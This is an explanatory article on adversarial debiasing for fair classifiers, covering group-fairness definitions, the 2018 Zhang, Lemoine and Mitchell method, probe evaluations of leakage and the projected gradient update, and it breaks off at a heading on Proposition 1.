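# Adversarial debiasing for fair classification: how it trains and why it is hard to control

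## Group fairness and the idea of training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier so that its predictions depend less on a protected attribute such as sex or race. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models together. The predictor performs the main task, such as estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan. The adversary predicts the applicant's group from the predictor's output. Training adjusts the predictor to make its own predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate.

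A classifier is a function that takes facts about a person, X, and returns a probability that some label Y is 1 rather than 0. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the weights W. To train it, an engineer picks a loss, L_P, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label: a probability of 0.9 on the right answer costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. The gradient of the loss, ∇L_P, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. A gradient step therefore moves every weight the other way:

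W ← W − η ∇L_P

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training is slow if η is too small, and the weights overshoot if it is too large. Training repeats the step many times, usually on small random batches of people. Nothing in this procedure concerns groups, so the classifier will learn a pattern tied to sex or race if that pattern helps to lower the loss.

### Three definitions of group fairness

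Z denotes the protected attribute and Ŷ the prediction. In an invented example, a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 60 men and 30 women would repay.

Demographic parity requires that predictions be independent of the group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 45 of 100 |
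| Women | 30 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 45 of 100 |

*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measures violations by the parity gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The parity gap is zero in this table.

In the table, the lender turned away 15 men who would have repaid and approved 15 women who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity permits this as long as the approval percentages match. They add that it can rule out a perfect classifier. A lender that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 60 men and 30 women, a parity gap of 30 percentage points.

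Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 52 of 100 |
| Women | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31 of 100 |

The lender now approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups, and the parity gap is 21 points. (Anyone checking the 2018 paper should know that its verbal definition of equalized odds conditions on Ŷ where it needs Y. The formula underneath has it right.)

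Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of that condition that concerns people with the favourable label, here the repayers:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 1)

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 58 of 100 |
| Women | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31 of 100 |

Repayers have the same 80% chance whatever their sex. Male defaulters still do better than female ones, 25% against 10%, so equalized odds fails.

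Equalized odds always allows a classifier that predicts the label Y perfectly, which is its main attraction over demographic parity. This advantage depends on the quality of the label. If Y records who was arrested or promoted, and those decisions were discriminatory, a classifier can match Y perfectly, satisfy equalized odds and reproduce the discrimination. Demographic parity doesn't rely on Y, so the choice between the two depends on how far one trusts the labels. The choice matters when the groups' base rates differ, because satisfying one definition then generally means violating the other.

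A classifier that approves nobody satisfies all three definitions, so a fairness figure is not very informative without an accuracy figure beside it.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Removing sex or race from the data before training doesn't work well as a remedy for unfair decisions, because other features usually carry the same information. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) describes the removed attribute as leaking back into the decisions through correlated features.

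Zhang and colleagues built a synthetic example small enough to check by hand. Each person belongs to group r, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A hidden quantity v varies around r with variance 1. Two noisy measurements of v, called u and w, each vary around v with variance 1. The classifier receives r and u and must predict whether w is above zero. One can think of u as a test score that helps predict the outcome but is also one point higher on average in group 1.

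An ordinary logistic regression on these data gives about σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Belonging to group 1 therefore counts as much as one extra point of u. When Zhang and colleagues added an adversary to pursue demographic parity, they instead obtained about σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), in which the weight on r is negative. This formula can be rewritten as σ(0.6(u − r) + 0.6). Because u − r has the same distribution in both groups, subtracting r exactly cancels the group signal that u carries.

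The paper gives only these two formulas, but the underlying distributions determine the rest. With a cut-off of one half, the shares of positive predictions are roughly as follows.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| Ordinary model, σ(0.7u + 0.7r) | 50% | 92% | 42 points |
| Same model refitted without r | 61% | 84% | 23 points |
| Debiased model, σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6) | 76% | 76% | 0 points |

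Deleting r closes only about half of the gap. The ordinary model's gap is also much wider than the gap in the labels, because a hard cut-off can turn a moderate difference in probability into a large difference in decisions.

The debiased model needs r as an input. A logistic model with only u as an input could reach parity only by giving u no weight, and then everyone would get the same output. To use u and still reach parity, the model has to treat people with the same score differently. At u = 1, it returns about 0.77 for someone in group 0 and 0.65 for someone in group 1. In this example, demographic parity requires that difference, so a different training method would not remove it.

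### Where the method belongs and where it came from

Researchers classify methods for reducing unfairness by when they act, and the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) uses the three standard categories. Pre-processing alters the training data, for instance by giving some people more weight or changing some labels. Post-processing adjusts a finished model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues do this by choosing separate cut-offs for each group, sometimes with a random element. In-processing changes the training itself, as adversarial debiasing does. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) classifies the version of adversarial debiasing in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, as in-processing.

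According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processed data can be used to train any model, post-processing avoids retraining, and in-processing typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness because it optimizes both together. That balance depends on the joint optimization working, which is not a safe assumption when two models are trained against each other. Beutel and colleagues prefer training-time methods because adjusting cut-offs by group requires knowing each person's group when the model is in use, and that information is often unavailable.

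The idea of training one network against another predates its use for fairness, and Edwards and Storkey trace it to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. Its best-known form is the generative adversarial network, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for producing realistic images. A generator makes fakes, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Ideally, the fakes come to match the real data so closely that the discriminator can do no better than give every sample a probability of one half.

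The use of an adversary to hide an attribute came out of domain adaptation, which aims to make a classifier trained on one kind of data (film reviews, say) work on another (book reviews). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer for this purpose, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed it at length. The network has shared early layers that feed a label classifier and a domain classifier. During training, the reversal layer flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The domain classifier therefore learns to identify the domain while the shared layers learn to remove the information it relies on.

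The domain-adaptation scheme becomes a fairness method when the adversary predicts a person's group instead of the domain. Edwards and Storkey made this change in 2015, naming the domain-adaptation work as their inspiration. Their adversary takes as input an internal representation of each person, which a separate classifier can then use. Beutel and colleagues, at Google, combined the same idea with gradient reversal and studied how much group data the adversary needs. In most of their tests, data on 500 people, about 1.5% of the training set, was enough to change the fairness measures appreciably. Giving the adversary equal numbers of men and women strengthened the effect and reduced the variation between repeated runs.

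Zhang and colleagues then moved the adversary from the internal representation to the predictor's output. This ties it more directly to the fairness definitions, which all concern outputs. They also replaced plain gradient reversal with their own update, which includes a projection term.

### The two standard datasets

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996) contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to use features such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex is often used as the protected attribute. In the test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000.

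COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists built the COMPAS dataset for *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by matching scores from Broward County, Florida, to later criminal records. The main file covers 7,214 people. The task is to predict a new arrest within two years, and race is the usual protected attribute.

Both are flawed. An income of $50,000 in 1994 was above the 88th percentile for Black Americans and the 89th for women, so nearly everyone in those groups has the same label. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the data with exact incomes and varied the threshold. For the three fairness methods it tested, none of them adversarial, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate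 how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier fair.

The COMPAS dataset has a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the two-year file includes 998 reoffenders whom a consistent cut-off date would have excluded. Including them raises the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the error distorts comparisons based on equalized odds less than measures that depend on the overall reoffending rate. Researchers still use both Adult and COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS in the literature it covered, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) includes both among its four benchmarks.

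### The objective

Let U be the adversary's weights and L_A its loss, which is high when it guesses the protected attribute badly. The contest between the two models then fits into one line:

min over W, max over U: L_P(W) − α L_A(W, U)

The inner step holds the predictor fixed and maximizes the expression over the adversary's weights. These weights appear only in the second term, which has a minus sign, so maximizing the expression means minimizing L_A. This gives the best adversary against that predictor. The outer step then chooses the predictor that minimizes the expression against its best adversary, which requires a small L_P (accurate predictions) and a large L_A (an adversary that does badly even at its best).

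The number α, sometimes written λ, sets how strongly the adversary influences the predictor. At zero, the adversary has no influence, and the result is the model trained without debiasing. As α grows, training increasingly favors a predictor that gives everyone the same output, since no adversary can learn anything from it.

Ganin and colleagues write their objective in this form, with domain in place of group. Zhang and colleagues specify the predictor's update directly, and their projection term does not follow from the formula above. In practice, nobody fully solves the inner maximization before each predictor update. Edwards and Storkey considered that unrealistic and adopted a heuristic from Goodfellow and colleagues, alternating one gradient step for the adversary with one for the rest of the network. They did not guarantee that this converges, only that the updates stay at a solution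 of the min-max problem once they reach one.

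## What the adversary sees and what its failure proves

The min-max formula leaves open what the adversary receives as input, and that choice determines which definition of fairness the training pursues. Zhang and colleagues match inputs to definitions like this:

| Goal | The adversary's inputs | People it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the prediction Ŷ | everyone |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ and the true label Y | everyone |
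| Equality of opportunity | Ŷ | only those with the favourable label |

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of group, so the adversary needs only the prediction. Under equalized odds, the prediction may depend on group, but only through the true label. If men repay loans more often than women, accurate approvals reveal something about sex, and an adversary given only the approvals would push the predictor to suppress it. An adversary that is also given the true label, in this case whether the applicant repaid, already has whatever repayment reveals about sex, so the prediction can lower its loss only by adding further information about sex.

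Here Ŷ is the predictor's output probability, such as 0.62, not the yes/no decision. A tiny change in the predictor's weights shifts the probability slightly but usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the decision provides no gradient for training.

The adversary can also take a hidden layer as input, as Edwards and Storkey's adversary did. A hidden layer is a set of intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. It may hold hundreds of numbers per person, so it can carry far more information about the group than one probability can.

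### Why a loss at chance level implies independence

The adversary's loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's true group. An adversary that knows only the sizes of the groups does best by giving everyone those proportions. Its loss is then the entropy of Z:

H(Z) = −Σ P(Z = z) ln P(Z = z)

For two equal groups this is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural), which is the chance level.

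An adversary that sees the prediction Ŷ does best by outputting, for each value of Ŷ, the actual proportions of the groups among people with that prediction. Its loss is then the conditional entropy, H(Z | Ŷ), which never exceeds H(Z) and equals it only when Ŷ and Z are independent. Proposition 2 of the 2018 paper follows. If the best possible adversary still has a loss of H(Z), then Ŷ and Z are independent, which is the definition of demographic parity.

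The difference H(Z) − H(Z | Ŷ) is the mutual information between Z and Ŷ. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses mutual information to define how much an audio representation leaks about a speaker.

Proposition 3 extends the argument to equalized odds. The adversary now also receives Y, so its chance-level loss is H(Z | Y). If an optimal adversary can't get below that, Ŷ and Z are independent among people with the same label.

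The invented lender, with 60 repayers among 100 men and 30 among 100 women, shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The true label alone lets an adversary lower its loss from 0.693 to 0.647. Among repayers, where men outnumber women two to one, chance is 0.637. Against the lender's three sets of decisions, the best adversary of each kind would reach these losses:

| Decisions that satisfy | Decision only (chance 0.693) | Decision and true label (chance 0.647) | Decision, repayers only (chance 0.637) |
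|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.693 | 0.576 | 0.561 |
| Equalized odds | 0.670 | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.637 |

The decisions that satisfy demographic parity keep one adversary exactly at chance but reveal a lot about sex to the other two. Every rejected repayer is a man and every approved defaulter is a woman, so anyone with the true labels can identify the sex of those applicants with certainty. An adversary's failure is therefore evidence of fairness only under the definition that its inputs encode.

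Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found the same pattern in Dutch census data. The task was to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation, and the protected attribute was sex. They had removed half of the women with such occupations to widen the difference in base rates. A non-adversarial method that made the hidden representation nearly independent of sex cut the parity gap from 30 points to 1, but the equalized-odds gap, which compares error rates, rose from 5 points to 31.

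### What the proof assumes

Proposition 2 assumes the best possible adversary, the true distribution of the data, and a complete failure by that adversary to beat chance. Each of these conditions is hard to meet. Proposition 1 addresses whether training converges to such a point.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the argument also works for a restricted adversary, but supports a weaker conclusion. If the adversary can use only linear functions, its failure rules out only a linear relationship between the score and the group. Suppose everyone in group 0 gets a score of 0.5, while half of group 1 gets 0.2 and the other half 0.8, so both groups average 0.5. A logistic adversary that multiplies the score by a single weight stays at chance, because it can use only a difference in averages. Yet with a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1.

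An experiment by Parikh and colleagues suggests that this is a practical problem. On the Dutch data, they added a penalty that forced men and women with the same true label to have the same average score. The averages matched, but the penalty did not constrain the shapes of the two score distributions, and the equalized-odds gap rose from 5.5 points to about 8.

Another limit is that the proposition describes a whole distribution, while a real adversary trains on a sample, and the population may later change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and evaluated them on data where the base rates differed. For the models trained toward demographic parity, the parity gap grew from 2 points to 19. For those trained toward equalized odds, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 5 points to 3, because that definition compares people with the same label and doesn't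 depend on how common each label is.

When base rates differ, the classifier must also make errors for the adversary to fail completely. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, a known bound that Parikh and colleagues restate. The lender's base rates differ by 30 percentage points, and its parity decisions are wrong for 15% of the men and 15% of the women, so the error rates add up to exactly the minimum.

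### How faint the signal becomes near parity

An adversary close to chance might seem nearly as good as one at chance. The arithmetic is less reassuring. Take two equal groups and a yes/no output, with acceptance rates of 60% and 40%. Among accepted people, 60% belong to the favoured group, and among rejected people, 40% do. The best adversary reports these proportions, and its loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

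A gap of 20 percentage points lowers the adversary's loss by 0.020 nats, or about 3%. If the acceptance rates are ½ + δ and ½ − δ, where δ is half the gap, the loss falls by about 2δ².

| Acceptance rates | Parity gap | Best adversary's loss | Drop below chance | Best adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 40 points | 0.611 | 0.082 | 70% |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 0.673 | 0.020 | 60% |
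| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 0.688 | 0.005 | 55% |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | 0.692 | 0.001 | 52.5% |

The drop is 2δ², so halving the gap cuts the drop to a quarter. The slope is 4δ, so the pressure on the predictor to close the gap weakens in proportion to the gap and vanishes at parity. The pressure from the accuracy loss need not vanish there. If a small gap improves accuracy at all, then for any fixed α the minimum of L_P − αL_A is at a nonzero gap.

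Noise makes the gap even harder to detect from the adversary's loss. With a 5-point gap, the best adversary's loss on a single person is either 0.64 or 0.74, and its average over a batch of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.0016. That is larger than the 0.00125 drop in loss that the gap produces. It takes about 6,400 people for the drop to reach two standard errors, but only about 1,600 for the difference in acceptance rates to do so. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier satisfies demographic parity should therefore compare the rates directly and not rely on the adversary's loss.

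### Scores, decisions and the adversary of 2018

For their experiment on Adult, Zhang and colleagues designed a very small adversary:

s = σ((1 + |c|) · logit(ŷ))

ẑ = w · [s, sy, s(1 − y)] + b

The logit, the inverse of σ, turns a probability back into a number that can be arbitrarily large or small. Training sets c, b and the three weights in w. When c is 0, s is the predictor's score ŷ. As |c| grows, s moves toward 0 or 1. When 1 + |c| is 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The adversary can therefore learn to use the score, the decision at a cut-off of one half, or something in between. The added 1 keeps the multiplier on the logit from being zero, which would turn every score into 0.5 and hide the prediction. Zhang and colleagues feared that training would have trouble leaving that state.

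The inputs sy and s(1 − y) let the adversary weigh the prediction differently for people with different true labels. When y = 1, sy equals s and s(1 − y) is zero; when y = 0, the values are swapped. Zhang and colleagues expected this adversary to be able to exploit any departure from equalized odds, but the printed formula falls slightly short because it has no term for y alone. When s is close to 0, the adversary makes the same guess for both labels, so it can't represent every combination of decision and label and isn't quite the optimal adversary of Proposition 3.

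The sharpening matters because a score and the decisions based on it can differ in fairness. If the score is exactly independent of the group, every cut-off gives demographic parity. Otherwise, the gap depends on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues trained an ordinary model on a version of Adult with half of the high-earning women removed. Its parity gap was 40 points at a cut-off of 0.22, chosen on validation data, and 24 points at the default of 0.5. Two groups can also have quite different score distributions but the same acceptance rate at one particular cut-off.

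Acting on the output also seems to reduce predictive performance less than acting on a hidden layer. Parikh and colleagues measured AUC on the Dutch data, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The untreated model scored 0.90. Aligning the two groups' scores reduced this to 0.81, and aligning the hidden representation reduced it to 0.71, with nearly the same parity gap. Neither method used an adversary, but the comparison favours the 2018 decision to work on the output.

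Zhang and colleagues left open whether more complex predictors require more complex adversaries, but suspected that a very simple adversary is enough when the label and the group are both discrete. This is plausible for an adversary that reads decisions, since a yes/no decision and a yes/no label have only four combinations, however large the predictor is. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an adversary that reads a hidden layer.

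### A fair predictor or a weak adversary?

When an adversary performs at chance, the predictor may be fair, or the adversary may just be bad at its task. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked for the second possibility in an audit of knowledge-tracing models, which predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They trained four architectures on two datasets, Eedi (15.9 million answers to mathematics questions) and OULAD (about 167,000 assessment submissions by Open University students). A two-layer adversary received the hidden state through gradient reversal. It predicted gender on OULAD, and either gender or eligibility for free school meals (a common British proxy for poverty) on Eedi.

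At λ = 1, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 nats of the base-rate entropy. To check that the adversary could learn, Dang and colleagues also trained with λ = 0.1. For DKT, a recurrent network, the loss on OULAD then fell to 0.666, against a chance level of 0.692, so the adversary evidently worked when the hidden state contained information about the protected attribute. For AKT, an attention-based model, the loss stayed at chance even at λ = 0.1, so the check is less convincing for that model.

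ABROCA, the fairness measure Dang and colleagues used, barely moved. It is the area between the two groups' ROC curves, so it is zero when the curves coincide. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off varies. The table shows ABROCA for gender on OULAD, with each model's overall AUC before treatment and at λ = 1. At the two weaker settings, AUC stayed within 0.001 of the untreated value.

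| Model | ABROCA, untreated | ABROCA, λ = 0.1 | ABROCA, λ = 0.3 | ABROCA, λ = 1 | AUC, untreated | AUC, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| DKVMN | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.841 | 0.839 |
| SAKT | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.839 | 0.837 |
| AKT | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.711 |

The only large improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.20) and came with a collapse in accuracy. On Eedi, ABROCA for free-school-meal eligibility also barely changed, staying between 0.018 and 0.023.

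Dang and colleagues conclude that their adversary can recover little group information from the hidden features, and that the remaining bias probably comes from elsewhere, such as noisier labels for one group. This is compatible with the propositions. Their adversary didn't receive the true label, so its failure is evidence about demographic parity, whereas ABROCA compares how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones within each group. A model can predict positives at the same rate for each group and still rank one group's answers less accurately.

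A tolerance of 0.005 nats is also too loose to rule out a parity gap as large as the one in the untreated models. In the untreated Eedi models, that gap was about 11 points between students who were eligible for free meals and those who weren't. Given the sizes of the two groups, an 11-point gap in yes/no predictions would lower the adversary's loss only about 0.005 nats below chance. The audit reports parity and equalized-odds gaps only for the untreated models, so it is unclear whether the adversary reduced the gaps it was better suited to reduce.

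### What fresh probes recover

A stricter test is to freeze the trained model and train a new classifier, usually called a probe, to predict the group. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with tweets. Their network turned each tweet into a vector and predicted its sentiment, while an adversary tried to predict from the vector whether the author was Black or white (using dialect as a proxy). The groups were balanced, so guessing would be 50% accurate. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. A probe with the same architecture reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the training.

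The same thing happened with other tasks and with gender and age. Across the four combinations tested, probes reached 56.0% to 63.1% after adversarial training, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% without it. The training removed some of the information, but the rest could not be detected from the adversary's own score. The adversary probably missed it because it has to adapt to a network that changes at every step, while a probe can train at length on a fixed one.

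Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary, with uneven results. Enlarging its hidden layer helped with gender and age but not in the sentiment and race task. A higher λ helped in some cases, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%. Using five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train.

An adversary can also miss information because of how the network stores it. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), probes with the same design as the adversary could not predict the attribute from the raw representations, but they succeeded once the researchers put each feature on a standard scale. The raw representations therefore contained the information in a form the adversary couldn't use. More generally, *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) notes that current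 removal methods protect an attribute only against a particular class of classifiers.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, make the stronger claim that a network with no randomness and with one-to-one activation functions, such as the sigmoid, sends different people to different representations and so can't remove any information about the group. They backed this with about 225,000 model fits, using automated machine learning to search for the best probe, and concluded that such methods have serious trouble removing sensitive information. But the theorem also needs the weights to be one-to-one. The debiased model in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example, σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), is deterministic and uses a sigmoid, yet it removes the group signal completely. For example, it gives the same output to someone in group 0 with u = 1 and someone in group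 1 with u = 2. Cerrato and colleagues list other exceptions, including networks with random components and numbers stored at low precision.

Newer experiments still find a lot of leakage. Parikh and colleagues applied gradient reversal to networks that diagnose chest X-rays. Probes could still predict the patient's sex from the hidden features with an AUC of about 0.95, slightly below the 0.98 for a network trained without debiasing. In a smaller exploratory comparison, a more elaborate scheme with an ensemble of adversaries lowered the probe's AUC to as little as 0.52. Diagnostic AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 with that scheme and 0.84 without debiasing.

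In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a speaker-recognition network against separate adversaries for gender, age and accent. At λ = 5, a linear probe predicted gender with 67% accuracy, down from 90% on the untreated network. Nonlinear probes predicted age and accent no worse than before. About 80% of the speakers are men, so a probe that always answered "male" would be right about 80% of the time, and the gender accuracies need to be interpreted with care.

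All of this evidence concerns hidden representations, so it applies only partly to an adversary that reads the output. If the hidden layer is independent of the group, the output must be too. But the output can be independent even when the hidden layer isn't, because the last layer may ignore whatever the hidden layer contains about sex. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) also raises this possibility for attributes that probes can still read. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe of the untreated X-ray network's hidden features recovered sex with an AUC of 0.98, while a probe of its output score for edema, or fluid in the lungs, reached only 0.61.

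## How the predictor is updated

The adversary trains in the ordinary way: each step moves its weights U down the gradient of L_A. The predictor's step has to account for two losses at once. Let g_P be the gradient of L_P and g_A the gradient of L_A, both with respect to the predictor's weights W. (L_A has a gradient in W because the adversary's guess depends on the prediction, which depends on W.) Zhang and colleagues update the predictor by

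W ← W − η [g_P − proj(g_P onto g_A) − α g_A]

Without the last two terms, this would be ordinary training for accuracy. The term −α g_A pushes the adversary's loss up. Because the rule subtracts the whole bracket, the two minus signs cancel and the predictor's weights move in the direction of g_A.

The projection term is the part of g_P that lies along g_A:

proj(g_P onto g_A) = (g_P · g_A / g_A · g_A) g_A

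The dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. The subtraction leaves the part of g_P that is perpendicular to g_A, so a small step along it does not change the adversary's loss.

Zhang and colleagues give a reason for each addition. Without the projection term, a step that improves accuracy may also make the adversary's job easier. Without the α term, the predictor would never actively work against the adversary, and the randomness of training on small batches would probably push it into helping. One training step looks like this:

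```
for a batch of people with features x, labels y, groups z:

    ŷ   = predictor(x, W)
    ẑ   = adversary(ŷ, U)        # for equalized odds: adversary(ŷ, y, U)

    g_P = gradient of L_P(ŷ, y) in W
    g_A = gradient of L_A(ẑ, z) in W
    g_U = gradient of L_A(ẑ, z) in U

    if g_A = 0:   p = 0
    otherwise:    p = (g_P · g_A / g_A · g_A) g_A

    W = W − η (g_P − p − α g_A)
    U = U − η_A g_U
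```

If g_A is zero, there is no direction to project onto, and the 2018 paper sets the projection to zero. This convention affects where the update rule can stop.

### One step by hand

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g_P = (2, 1), g_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.25. The first weight affects both losses, and the second affects only the predictor's loss. For a small step, each loss changes by −η times the dot product of its gradient with the bracketed expression.

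| Rule | Bracket | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | (2, 1) | −5η | −2η |
| Without projection, g_P − α g_A | (1.75, 1) | −4.5η | −1.75η |
| With projection | (−0.25, 1) | −0.5η | +0.25η |

Without the projection, the step lowers the adversary's loss, so the predictions reveal more about the protected attribute. The rule includes a term meant to prevent this, but here it is too weak unless α exceeds 2. With the projection, any positive α raises the adversary's loss, but L_P falls only a ninth as fast.

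The projection stops the predictor's update from helping the adversary, but the update can still make the predictor worse at its own task. In this example, the projected step changes the predictor's loss L_P by −η(1 − 2α), so the loss rises when α is above 0.5.

The rule can also be read as a penalty whose strength adjusts automatically. Because the projection is a multiple of g_A, the bracket equals g_P − (α + c) g_A, where c = (g_P · g_A) / (g_A · g_A). In the example, c is 2 and the total strength, α + c, is 2.25. At every step, c has exactly the value needed to cancel the accuracy gradient's effect on the adversary's loss.

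That cancellation can slow progress on both aims. If g_P were (−2, 1), a step toward better accuracy would also raise the adversary's loss. The unprojected rule would then lower L_P by 5.5η and raise L_A by 2.25η. The projected rule would lower L_P by only 1.5η and raise L_A by only 0.25η, because it removes the component of g_P along the adversary's gradient whether or not the two aims conflict. *PCGrad*, a related method for training one model on several tasks, projects only when the gradients conflict.

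### Where the rule can rest

Training can settle only where the bracket is zero. The part of g_P left after projection is perpendicular to g_A, so Pythagoras gives the bracket's squared length:

|g_P − proj(g_P onto g_A)|² + α² |g_A|²

The two parts cannot cancel each other, so for any α above zero, their sum is zero only if g_A = 0. The projection is then zero by definition, which leaves only g_P, so g_P must be zero as well. The predictor therefore stops changing only where both losses have zero gradient.

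For a logistic regression, g_P is normally zero only at the untreated model. If that model's output reveals the group, g_A will generally be nonzero there for an optimal adversary, so the update rule has no fixed point. A network with a hidden layer has at least one more point where g_P is zero. Every weight there is zero except the output bias, which is set so that everyone gets the overall base rate. The predictor has collapsed at this point, and g_A is also zero.

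A small model shows what happens when accuracy and fairness conflict. Let

L_P = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

L_A = H − ½w₁²

where L_A is the loss of the best adversary and H is chance level. The weight w₁ carries group information and w₂ doesn't. The untreated model sits at (1, 1), and the predictor is fair when w₁ is zero. The square in L_A matches the earlier result that the adversary's advantage grows with the square of the parity gap.

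The plain penalty, L_P − αL_A, has its minimum where (w₁ − 1) + αw₁ = 0, so w₁ = 1/(1 + α). A larger α brings w₁ closer to zero.

Under the projected rule, g_P = (w₁ − 1, w₂ − 1) and g_A = (−w₁, 0). The projection sets the first entry of g_P to zero, so the bracket becomes (αw₁, w₂ − 1). Accuracy no longer affects w₁, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηα at each step. In the table, both rules start from the untreated model and use small steps.

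| α | Plain penalty, final w₁ | Projected rule, w₁ after 5/η steps | Projected rule, limit of w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | below 0.001 | 0 |

With the plain penalty, α determines where training ends, but with the projection it determines only how fast training approaches (0, 1), the most accurate of the fair models. The predictor doesn't stay at that point, because when w₁ is exactly 0, g_A is zero and the projection disappears. The accuracy gradient (−1, 0) then moves the predictor away.

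In real training, α has some influence that it lacks in this model, for two reasons. First, engineers stop training after a fixed number of steps, so a setting that controls speed still affects the final model, as the third column shows. Second, the projection depends on the direction of g_A but not on its length, and near parity g_A is so short that random variation between batches largely determines its direction. A random direction in a space of n weights captures on average 1/n of the squared length of g_P, so in a network with thousands of weights, removing the projection leaves the accuracy gradient almost intact. The rule then behaves much like the plain penalty, and its balance point depends on α again.

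Published work on the plain penalty mostly fits this derivation. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, credit the 2018 method but write the objective as L_P − αL_A, with no projection. They estimate forest cover from satellite images and want the errors to be unrelated to features such as nearby roads. They report that the bias remains if α is too low, and that the model may make erratic predictions just to raise the adversary's loss if α is too high. They therefore compare error and bias at several values of α before choosing one.

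*Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (Raff and Sylvester, 2018) describes its reversal method as insensitive to the value of its single hyperparameter. This is harder to reconcile with a resting point that changes with α. The claim could still hold over a limited range of values, or on data where the group signal adds little to accuracy.

### Proposition 1

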